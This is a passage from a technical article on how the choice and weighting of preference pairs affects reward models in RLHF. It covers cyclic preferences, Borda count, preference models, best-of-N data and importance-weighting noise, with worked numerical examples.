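When both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from a policy, every pair the policy can write has some chance of appearing, but changing the policy can still reorder the fitted scores. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. If the policy writes B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons against the policy's responses, B 50% and C 32.5%, so the fitted reward ranks A first. If reinforcement learning then moves the policy until it writes A 90% of the time, and the developer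 reweights the comparisons to match, C ranks first with a win rate of 58%. If the policy moves to C, B ranks first with 67%, and when it moves to B, A ranks first again. The weights are correct at each step, but they can't identify a fixed best response because these preferences are cyclic.

Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores get any pair's win probability wrong, whether or not preferences are circular, another policy that can write the same responses would lead to different scores. By the win-rate condition, if the fit is wrong about $y$ against $y'$, its errors on $y$'s other opponents must cancel this one. The proof halves the probability of every response except $y'$ and gives the freed probability to $y'$. The errors then no longer cancel, so the old scores no longer satisfy the condition. The theorem doesn't establish how far the scores move,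 and they may barely change if the Bradley-Terry model is nearly right.

### The same responses in different pairs

The pairing rule can change what a reward model learns even if every response is as common as before and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For example, suppose a prompt has four responses, numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3 by the value of the reward model's only input feature. Their true rewards are 0, 1, −1 and 0 respectively, and the reward model can only learn a score of the form $\theta$ times the feature.

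If labelers compare 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, the response with the larger feature has a true reward 1 higher in both pairs. Its feature is also 1 larger, so $\theta = 1$ fits perfectly. If labelers compare 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, the response with the larger feature has a true reward 1 lower in both pairs. Its feature is 2 larger, so $\theta = -0.5$ fits perfectly. Each response appears in a quarter of the positions under both rules.

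Mixtures of the two rules give values in between. With a share $a$ of pairs that differ by 1 and $1-a$ that differ by 2, the best $\theta$ solves

$$a\,\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big] + 2(1-a)\,\big[\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big] = 0.$$

The 2 appears because a change in $\theta$ moves the predicted gap twice as far when the features differ by 2.

| Pairs 0–1 and 2–3 | Pairs 0–2 and 1–3 | Best $\theta$ | Response with the highest score |
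|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.52 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.19 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.45 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | −0.5 | 0 |

The sign of $\theta$ changes when two-thirds of the pairs differ by 1. Above that share, reinforcement learning would push the policy towards response 3, and below it, towards response 0. People like response 1 best, but no value of $\theta$ ranks it first.

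Suppose pairs 0–1 and 2–3 make up 90% of the data and pairs 0–2 and 1–3 make up 10%, while the target population has the reverse proportions. Each of the four responses occurs equally often in the data and the target, so its ratio $w(y)$ is 1. Both $w(y)\,w(y')$ and $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$ then equal 1 for every pair, and the fitted value stays at 0.52 when the correct value for the target is −0.45. Correcting the fit requires weights computed from pair frequencies, which are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for 0–1 and 2–3, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for 0–2 and 1–3.

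If the model had a free score for each response, the mixture would make no difference as long as the data contained both kinds of pair. The comparisons would then connect all four responses, and the fit would recover the true rewards. The errors arise because the scores must depend on a single feature. The fitted value, $\theta = 0.52$, balances small errors on many pairs against large errors on a few. It predicts 63% for the pairs that make up nine-tenths of the data, where the true probability is 73%, and 74% for the other tenth, where the true probability is 27%.

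A real reward model has the same form with many more features. Liu and colleagues describe its last step as a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, so fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between two representations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 such numbers, and the fit balances errors along each one. That leaves far more room to fit the truth than one feature does, and developers usually train the representation as well. The one-feature example proves that pairing can matter when every response ratio is 1, but it doesn't show how much pairing matters for a model of that size.

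### Weighting by the winner alone

A weight that depends on the label changes the answer even for a well-specified reward model with unlimited data. Take the simplest such weight, the response ratio of the winner. Under the true preferences, the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $e^{r^*(y)-r^*(y')}$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. Each win for $y$ now counts $w(y)$ times and each win for $y'$ counts $w(y')$ times, so the odds in the weighted data are

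$$\frac{w(y)}{w(y')}\,e^{\,r^*(y)-r^*(y')} = e^{\,[r^*(y)+\log w(y)]\,-\,[r^*(y')+\log w(y')]}.$$

These odds follow a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are $r^*(y)+\log w(y)$, and the loss learns those scores up to a constant for each prompt. In the earlier example, where the long answer won 60 comparisons out of 100, the true score gap is log 1.5 = 0.41. The two response ratios differ by a factor of 9, so the learned gap is 0.41 + log 9 = 2.60, which gives the 93% found there.

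The KL penalty subtracts $\beta \log w(y)$, which cancels only part of the extra term. When training resumes, a response's total reward is $r^*(y) + (1-\beta)\log w(y)$, so responses that the policy has already made more probable get more than $r^*(y)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that has become a thousand times as probable gains 6.9 points from the biased reward and loses 0.35 to the penalty.

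Small chance differences between responses can then grow. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the current policy has moved slightly towards one of them, so that this response's ratio is 1.1 times the other's. The best policy for the biased reward raises this factor to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that gives $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. If the developer then recomputed the winner's weights and trained again, the next best policy would raise 6.7 to the twentieth power. Real training runs stop well short of the best policy, so the factor would grow more slowly, but it would still grow whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

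Weighting by the loser's ratio alone has the opposite effect and subtracts $\log w(y)$ from the learned score, adding to the penalty for drift. Weighting by the product $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$ cancels both biases, because swapping the winner and loser leaves the product unchanged.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a rule used in voting. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses, each counted equally. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs chosen uniformly at random, a score for each response that can be set independently of the others, and a small penalty on large scores.

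This follows from the win-rate condition, which requires each response's predicted win rate to match its actual one. When every response faces the same opponents, a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the higher actual win rate gets the higher score. This argument fails if the pairing rule gives different responses different opponents, because a response compared mostly with weak ones can win often even if its score should be low.

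Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of the students have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Say 20% of students gain 10 points from the information and 80% lose 1 point. The average student gains 1.2 points, but people prefer an answer without the information 80% of the time, so the reward model ranks that answer higher. Reweighting prompts or responses can't correct this, because a comparison doesn't record how much the labeler cared.

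Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response's utility. But they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

They also trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. Training on one half amounts to giving the other a weight of zero, so a developer's weighting of the two halves can decide which of two answers scores higher. The labeling rule changes along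 with the prompts, so this is not pure covariate shift, but it is still good evidence that the preferences in a widely used dataset do not come from a single set of scores.

The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps the same data but has the model predict a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4% for one version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

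Later papers examine what happens when opponents are not sampled uniformly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) defines the Borda count as a response's win rate against opponents drawn from the sampling distribution, so the ranking depends on that distribution even with unlimited data. The paper studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and reports similar conclusions for RLHF. In its example, half the labelers give responses 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average reward, 5 against 4.5 for response 1. Response 1 wins 49.8% of its comparisons with response 2, but it beats response 3 57.5% of the time, while response 2 does so 52.0% of the time. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses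 and the other two share the rest equally, the fit ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first.

Solving the win-rate condition shows that the gap between the learned scores of responses 1 and 2 changes by less than 0.01, which would hardly affect a policy with the usual penalty. The fit was already wrong before the shift, because it scored the two responses as nearly equal although their average rewards differ by 0.5. Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for the four possible answers from the choices of different political groups. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the answers changed which one had the highest win rate. They selected this question from many, so the result shows that such reversals can occur with real opinions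 but not how common they are.

Procaccia and colleagues focus on near-duplicates. Language models often produce several answers that differ by a word or two, and each copy counts as another opponent. Under the circular preferences above, with one copy each of A, B and C drawn independently and equally often, A has the highest win rate at 53%. Adding a near-copy of C changes the win rates to 50% for A, 55% for B and 47.5% for each version of C, so B ranks first even though no one's preferences have changed.

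Their remedy is to give an answer less weight if the data contain many similar ones and more if it is unusual. They prove that adding a near-copy then hardly changes the learned reward. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as labelers, near-copies changed the standard method's output significantly more than the weighted method's. If the current policy writes many versions of C, importance weighting with a density ratio makes C a more important opponent, while the duplicate weight treats all the versions roughly as one. A developer has to choose between accuracy on what the policy now writes and scores that don't depend on how often the policy repeats itself.

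In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a constant $k$, so that a higher $k$ makes choices less random. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $k/2$. With $k = 10$, any method would leave some population with at most about a fifth of the best achievable average.

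For RLHF with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, the worst case grows at least exponentially with $k$ when the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. When the pairing rule makes them dependent, no function of $k$ bounds the worst case. These results assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and a free score for each response, so they aren't caused by too little data or too few features. A typical population may do much better than the worst one, but the results prove that a bad pairing rule alone can ruin a reward model.

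### Reward models and preference models

Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model instead of a reward model that gives each response a single score. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first to the second. They argue that, unlike a reward model, it "essentially does not" depend on the distribution of its training responses.

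Positive weights on the pairs don't change what a preference model with a free number for each pair learns, for the same reason they don't matter for a well-specified reward model. The model can predict every true percentage exactly, whatever the preferences are, and the loss on each pair is lowest at that percentage. With 100 responses to a prompt, a preference model can have 4,950 separate probabilities, while a reward model has 99 free gaps between scores. In the circular example, the preference model would learn 70%, 70% and 40% from any mixture that contains all three pairs.

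Munos and colleagues choose a policy without scores by looking for one that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. For the circular preferences, this policy produces A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Against it, each of the three responses wins exactly half its comparisons. A policy trained on scores would concentrate on whichever response happened to rank first.

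Gölz and colleagues support this part of the proposal. In their analysis, the Nash method has a distortion of about $k/2$ regardless of how the developer samples the pairs or how far the policy may move. This matches the best guarantee any method can give when each person makes one comparison. Their version calculates win rates directly from the comparisons, so the result applies to a preference model with no approximation error.

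Munos and colleagues note that with an approximate model or finite data, the learned preferences may still depend on the data distribution, because the model approximates better where it has more data. Their result also covers only pairs of responses that can occur in the data. If labelers never compared A with C, a preference model has to extrapolate how often they would prefer A, just as a reward model does.

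The four responses with features 0 to 3 show how an approximate preference model fails. Suppose the model's only input is the difference between the two features. It can fit every pair in the earlier table exactly, whatever the mixture, by learning that people prefer the larger feature 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 27% of the time when it is 2. But responses 1 and 2 also differ by 1, and people prefer response 2 only 12% of the time. The model must predict the same preference for every pair that differs by 1, so its prediction depends on how often labelers compare each pair. If they compare 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 equally often, it learns 53%. If 80% of these comparisons are between 1 and 2, it learns 24%.

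Taking two responses as input therefore makes misspecification less likely but does not rule it out. Munos and colleagues also expect that developers who repeatedly collect data and retrain will have to relearn a reward model completely each time but can add to an existing preference model. Their theorem supports the weaker claim that the best reward model changes by some unspecified amount whenever the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

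Munos and colleagues also tested the full method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. It preferred summaries from their best-performing Nash policy to those from an RLHF policy about 60% of the time. They warn that a fair comparison is difficult because the Nash policy learned from a preference model and the RLHF policy from a reward model, and the two models may differ in quality. The judge's preference could come from the training method, the quality of the models or the shift in responses, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

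## Why pairs from one policy differ from pairs during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses one at a time. Pairs still matter because the scores for a prompt are meaningful only up to an added constant, so a training run can learn only from the differences between them. The direction of the next policy update depends on differences between two responses from the current policy, so these pairs are weighted by $w(y)\,w(y')$. The total improvement since training began depends on differences between a current response and a reference response, so these pairs are weighted by $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$.

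### The next update

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. For a fixed prompt (leaving $x$ out of the notation), that direction is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $R$ is the reward including the KL penalty, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more probable, in proportion to its reward.

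This formula contains only single responses. To bring in pairs, draw another response $y'$ independently from the same policy and take the average of

$$\big(R(y)-R(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big).$$

Multiplying out gives four products. In two of them, the reward and the gradient belong to the same response, and each of these averages $\nabla J$. In the other two, they belong to different responses. Since the draws are independent, the average of each such product is the average reward times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$. That last average is zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and no change in the parameters can alter their sum. The total is therefore $2\nabla J$, and

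$$\nabla J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(y)-R(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big)\Big].$$

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) proves this as a lemma. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes the same quantity as a covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability, which shows that adding a constant to every reward does not change it.

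Some training methods already work this way, including REINFORCE leave-one-out, which is described in the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). It draws several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others. With two responses, this is the pairwise formula, and with more, it averages that formula over all the pairs. If two responses score 101 and 100, the single-response formula gives both a large push toward higher probability, and the excess cancels only over many samples. The pairwise formula uses only the difference of 1.

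Suppose the earlier policy, which writes long answers 90% of the time, has the log-odds of a long answer as its only parameter, and long answers are worth 1 point more than short ones. The two log-probability gradients then differ by 1 for a pair with one long and one short answer, and by 0 for a pair of equal length. Among independent pairs from this policy, 82% have equal length and contribute nothing to the gradient. The other 18% have one of each, so the gradient is ½ × 0.18 × 1 × 1 = 0.09.

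If the reward model misjudges the gap between two responses, the mistake enters the update through the same formula. The reward model must therefore be accurate on independent pairs from the current policy for the next update, so the correct weight for reference data is $w(y)\,w(y')$. Ackermann and colleagues give this reason for their choice, noting that policy updates estimate the value of the current policy's responses. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same product. It computes the pairwise gradient from responses that a slightly older version of the policy wrote and multiplies each pair's term by both response ratios. That version is only a few updates behind, whereas the reference policy may be a whole training run behind.

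### Why the Bradley-Terry loss is still slightly off target

Even with the right pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't weight errors quite as the update does. In the pairwise formula, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap counts the same whether the gap is small or large, but the loss measures errors in probability. If the true gap is 0.05 and the model predicts −0.05, the predicted preference is off by 2.5 percentage points. If the true gap is 2.05 and the model predicts 1.95, it is off by only 1.05 points, so the comparison corrects the model about 2.4 times less strongly.

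*PILAF* addresses this mismatch, which explains the exponential factor in its pairing rule. The rule oversamples pairs with a gap of 2 by a factor of 2.4, which cancels the weaker correction with only a small error when the model's gaps are nearly right. A developer could get the same effect from stored comparisons by dividing each weight by $\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, where $\Delta$ is the predicted gap.

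The proof in *PILAF* concerns DPO, in which the policy's own log-probabilities serve as the reward, so one set of parameters must satisfy both objectives. A separate reward model has its own parameters, so the match with the policy's update is looser. The experiments used fresh comparisons to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with a strong reward model in place of human judges. In the version that collected new comparisons after each pass through the data, the pairing rule cut labeling and computing costs by more than 40%.

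### The total gain

The improvement of the current policy over the reference policy is the difference between their average rewards. Since the difference of two averages is the average difference,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y')] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over mixed pairs. Subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives the gain on the full objective, because the reference policy's divergence from itself is zero.

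In the example, the current answer is long and the reference answer short in 45% of mixed pairs, for a gain of 1 point. The reverse is true in 5%, for a loss of 1 point. The average gain is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 points. This equals the increase in the share of long answers, from 0.5 to 0.9, times their value of 1 point.

The gain can also be written over pairs that come entirely from the reference policy, as

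$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(w(y)-w(y')\big)\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big].$$

This has the same form as the pairwise gradient, with response ratios in place of log-probability gradients. After one tiny update, each ratio is close to 1 plus the update size times the log-probability gradient, so the gain is the update size times $\nabla J$. Mixed pairs and independent pairs are the same at the start of training, and they begin to differ as the policy changes.

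Suppose the reward model overrates every long answer by 2 points. The table shows the resulting error in the next update and in the measured gain as the policy moves towards long answers.

| Current policy's share of long answers | Error in the next update | Error in the measured gain | Independent pairs with one long, one short | Mixed pairs with one long, one short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
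| 90% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 18% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% | 50% |

The error in the gain is the sum of the errors in all the updates so far. Once the policy writes almost nothing but long answers, the reward model's mistake about length hardly affects the next update, and independent pairs from the current policy contain little evidence of it. But the mistake has already moved the policy in the wrong direction, and mixed pairs still contain plenty of evidence of it.

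Which weight is better therefore depends on how far the policy will move before the developer next retrains the reward model. Over a few updates, accuracy on current pairs matters most. Over many updates, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the reward model's scores, which depends on the score gaps between all responses, including those the current policy rarely writes. A reward model trained almost entirely on long answers could badly misjudge the gap between long and short ones and push the policy toward answers that are too long or too short. Some researchers collect mixed pairs directly. *PILAF* cites a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues that samples one response from the current policy and the other from a reference model.

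### Pairs in real datasets

The two weight formulas hold when a developer samples two responses from one model and sends them to a labeler. Many datasets select pairs by other rules, and each rule needs its own denominator.

If the responses come from two models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the data record which model wrote which, the pair is still independent. The weight for two current responses is then

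$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_2(y')}.$$

If the data don't record which model wrote each response, the developer has to average over the two possible assignments in the denominator, as with mixed training pairs.

The label can cause more trouble than the pairing. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) lists datasets that compare models of different sizes, and others that use different prompts to produce the preferred and the rejected response. Suppose a developer records the larger model's response as the winner without asking labelers. If the larger model writes long answers 80% of the time and the smaller one 40%, the long answer wins in 48% of all pairs and loses in 8%, so it wins 86% of the pairs with unequal length. The reward model learns to score long answers log 6 = 1.79 higher than short ones, even if people don't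 care about length. No ratio of response probabilities corrects this, because the error is in the label factor.

Best-of-N data are even more common. The best of the $N$ responses is the winner, and the loser might be a separate draw, a random one of the remaining $N-1$, or the worst of the $N$. The table shows how often each rule produces a given pair, relative to two plain draws from the same model. $F$ is the fraction of the model's responses that are worse than $y$, and $F_{\text{hi}}$ and $F_{\text{lo}}$ are its values for the better and worse response in the pair. The last two columns use $N=4$. The formulas assume that ties are negligible, and the formula for a random loser follows from a lemma by Pukdee and colleagues.

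| Winner and loser | Independent? | Frequency relative to two plain draws | Top 10% against median | 55th against 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain draws | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of $N$, separate draw | Yes, if the data record which is which | $\frac N2\big(F(y)^{N-1}+F(y')^{N-1}\big)$ | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Best of $N$, random other | No | $\frac N2 F_{\text{hi}}^{N-2}$ | 1.62 | 0.61 |
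| Best of $N$, worst of $N$ | No | $\frac{N(N-1)}2\big(F_{\text{hi}}-F_{\text{lo}}\big)^{N-2}$ | 0.96 | 0.015 |

To reweight such data to match independent pairs from the current policy, a developer would divide $w(y)\,w(y')$ by the entry in the third column. To match mixed pairs, the developer would divide $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$ by the same entry. Close pairs are so rare when the best response is compared with the worst that their entry is 0.015, and dividing by it multiplies their weight by 67.

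When the loser is drawn separately from the $N$ candidates, it can also be better than the best of them, and the worse response is then labeled the winner. With $N=4$ this happens one time in five. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss fits these labels exactly, with a score equal to the log of the ratio of the winner's distribution to the loser's. When ties are negligible, this score is $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant. It ranks responses correctly, but the size of the gaps depends on $N$. For the same judge and responses, the learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 1.76 with $N=4$ and 8.8 with $N=16$. With the KL penalty unchanged, the larger gaps allow the policy to drift much further.

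When the loser comes from the same $N$ responses, the better response always wins, so the loss has no minimum at finite scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores are bounded, the fitted gaps approach those of the independent version as $N$ grows. The error shrinks like $1/(N-1)$ when the loser is chosen at random and exponentially when it is the worst response.

### More decisive pairs, fewer connections

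Larger $N$ gives clearer comparisons but concentrates them on the best responses. When the loser is a separate draw, almost every comparison at large $N$ includes the top response, so responses in the middle are rarely compared with one another. Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss of information with a quantity they call connectivity, which is low when the training pairs provide little information about the gaps between responses in the test pairs.

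In the synthetic data, larger $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons on, pairs ($N=2$) did at least as well, and with 131,072 comparisons they beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. For a test on real prompts, the researchers generated responses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, took labels from a strong reward model, and trained only the final layer of a new reward model. Accuracy with 2,048 comparisons at $N=16$ matched that with 8,192 comparisons at $N=2$, though $N=16$ needed twice as many generated responses. Larger $N$ never did worse in this test, perhaps because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all responses.

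Their other experiments are more relevant to weighting for the current policy. They varied the proportion of responses in the data from different parts of the quality range, trained reward models with $N=4$, and tested them on fixed pairs. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding more high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

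The explanation follows from $(N-1)\log F$, under which the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the data that lies between them in quality. A reward model therefore needs many mediocre answers in its training data to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards high-scoring responses, and weighting the training data towards current pairs shifts the data the same way. A reward model trained on the shifted data could therefore get worse at recognizing harmful answers. These experiments reshaped the data by hand and involved no reinforcement learning, so they suggest the direction of the effect but don't measure its size in a training run.

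### Keeping only clear winners

Developers sometimes drop comparisons without a clear winner. If they keep a pair with probability $a(y,y')$, the pair's frequency changes in proportion to $a$, so the correct weight must include a factor of $1/a$. Because $a$ depends on how clearly one response beats the other, the two responses in a kept pair are dependent even if they were sampled independently. Reweighting cannot recover pairs that are always dropped.

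Filtering for agreement between labelers also changes the labels. Suppose three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If each person prefers the long answer 60% of the time, all three prefer it in 21.6% of cases and all three prefer the short one in 6.4%. The long answer therefore wins 77% of the time in the remaining data, and the learned reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.22. In general, requiring three people to agree multiplies the true log-odds by three. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, every gap triples and the ranking doesn't change, but the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had been cut to a third. The filter also makes close pairs rarer, because it keeps 28% of these pairs but 73% of pairs that people judge 90 to 10.

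### Choosing pairs for what they teach

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the fact that generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive. They propose generating many responses to each prompt and asking people about only the most informative pairs. They prove that, with $n$ labels, the shortfall of a DPO policy from the best achievable one is, up to constants, no more than

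$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big),$$

and that no other way of using the labels can do better than this on average. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly the best policy's behavior changes with each direction in its parameters. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the labeled pairs differ along each direction, and the dagger marks a generalized inverse. The quantity is small when labeled pairs differ most in the directions that matter most.

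In the length example, suppose the best policy writes long answers 90% of the time. Only 18% of independent pairs from that policy contain one long and one short answer, and the other pairs provide no information about length. A developer who labeled only the mixed pairs would therefore need 18% as many labels for the same guarantee.

This advice seems to contradict the case for matching the current policy's pairs because Han and colleagues assume a well-specified model, for which the choice of pairs affects only precision. If the model is misspecified, the choice of pairs also changes what it learns. A developer could still label informative pairs and correct for their selection, because the selection probabilities are known, but the correction would lose some of the precision gained.

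Their experiments compared pair-selection rules for DPO policies, not separate reward models. In simulations that fit the theory, choosing pairs in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities did worst and barely improved with more labels, while their design was close to the theoretical optimum. They also used 175 comparisons to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, choosing either 175 prompts from 1,000 or, for each prompt, one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses. Both methods gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than the baseline, over 30 and 80 runs respectively.

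In a test on dialogue, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on a selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4.1 judged the model's answers to 500 test prompts at each of three levels of randomness, and the model had a higher win rate each time than a baseline trained on the first comparisons in the dataset. If the dataset's order isn't random, some of the advantage could come from a more varied mix of prompts in the selected comparisons.

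Han and colleagues point out that a model learns almost nothing from comparisons between near-duplicate responses, however many are collected. This matters for data from a policy late in training, because its responses to the same prompt may differ very little.

### Why accuracy falls when responses become alike

Researchers often judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Pukdee and colleagues note that an error in the scores flips a ranking only if it exceeds the true gap between the two responses. Accuracy therefore depends on the size of the gaps as well as the errors.

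Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to each. For two independent responses, the accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arctan(\tau/\varepsilon)}{180^\circ}.$$

With an error of 0.5, the reward model's accuracy is 85% when the responses' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, 75% when it is 0.5, and 65% when it is 0.25. Accuracy falls because the responses are closer together, while the model's error on each response stays the same. On a mixed pair with a true gap of 2, its accuracy would be 99.8%.

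Accuracy on the current policy's pairs can fall simply because the true reward gaps between responses are smaller, so a fall is weak evidence that the reward model has become worse at scoring them. Testing for that requires comparing the predicted gaps with the true ones, which is possible when a gold reward model supplies scores but hard with human choices alone. The fall still matters for training, because smaller true gaps mean a smaller useful signal in each update while the errors are as large as before. Reweighting the comparisons might reduce the errors, but it cannot widen the true gaps.

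### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, changing the policy changes the prompts as well as the responses, because the prompt for the model's third reply contains its first two replies. The same is true of an agent, a model that works through a task by taking actions and reading their results.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, work with simulated robots, where the probability of a sequence of states and actions is the probability of the starting state times, at each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking the ratio for two policies cancels everything except the action probabilities. For a conversation, with $x_t$ the whole history before turn $t$ and $y_s$ the model's reply at turn $s$, this gives

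$$\frac{p^*(x_t)}{p(x_t)}=\prod_{s<t}\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x_s)}.$$

The prompt ratio is hard to compute when it depends on who uses the model. But if users would reply to a given history as before, the probabilities of their messages cancel, and the prompt ratio is a product of response ratios that the developer can calculate.

If the reference policy opens with a clarifying question in 10% of conversations and the current policy does so in 50%, histories that open with one are five times as common under the current policy. Other histories are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times as common. The full weight for a comparison between two possible next replies is this prompt ratio, counted once, times the weight for the pair of replies. The ratios multiply over successive actions, so if each of an agent's actions is 1.2 times as probable under the current policy, the history after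 20 actions is about 38 times as probable.

The same change can count as a shift in prompts or in responses, depending on what labelers compare. If they judge two whole conversations that began with the same user message, the earlier replies are part of each response, and the weight for two current conversations is the product of their ratios. If they judge two candidate replies to one history, the earlier replies are part of the prompt. Leaving out the prompt ratio in that case would train the reward model on situations the current policy no longer gets into.

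Pairs of agent runs may also share circumstances. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) analyzes runs that follow the same schedule of outside events, so that one run doesn't look better just because it was luckier. The two runs are independent only once the schedule is fixed, and the schedule doesn't depend on the policy, so it is in effect part of the prompt. The paper proves that this pairing adds no bias to the policy gradient.

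Taranovic and colleagues study a different mismatch that also affects long tasks. Methods for robots usually fit step scores so that their sum predicts which of two segments of behavior wins a comparison, then train the policy on each step's score. Step scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and of 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 have the same sum, so they fit a comparison equally well but would train the policy differently. Their method, PAWS, updates the policy with the score of the whole segment, and it outperformed established methods on simulated manipulation and movement tasks. The segments came from a fixed dataset, so the result doesn't show what happens when a changing policy alters its own prompts. The same mismatch arises when a developer fits a reward model to whole agent transcripts and then uses it to score individual actions. Reweighting the transcripts to match the current policy adds no information about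 how to divide a transcript's score among its steps.

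## What the weights cost in data, and what the error bounds prove

Importance weights correct the average loss but make it noisier, because some comparisons get large weights and others get weights near zero. The amount of noise depends on which weights the developer uses. When the weights target independent pairs from the current policy, the noise rises very quickly as the policy moves away from the reference.

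### Counting the comparisons that are left

The effective sample size is the number of fresh examples from the target population that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the usual approximation to a 1992 technical report by Kong. If the weights average 1, then $n$ weighted examples are worth about

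$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

If four comparisons have weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 4, so the effective sample size is one comparison.

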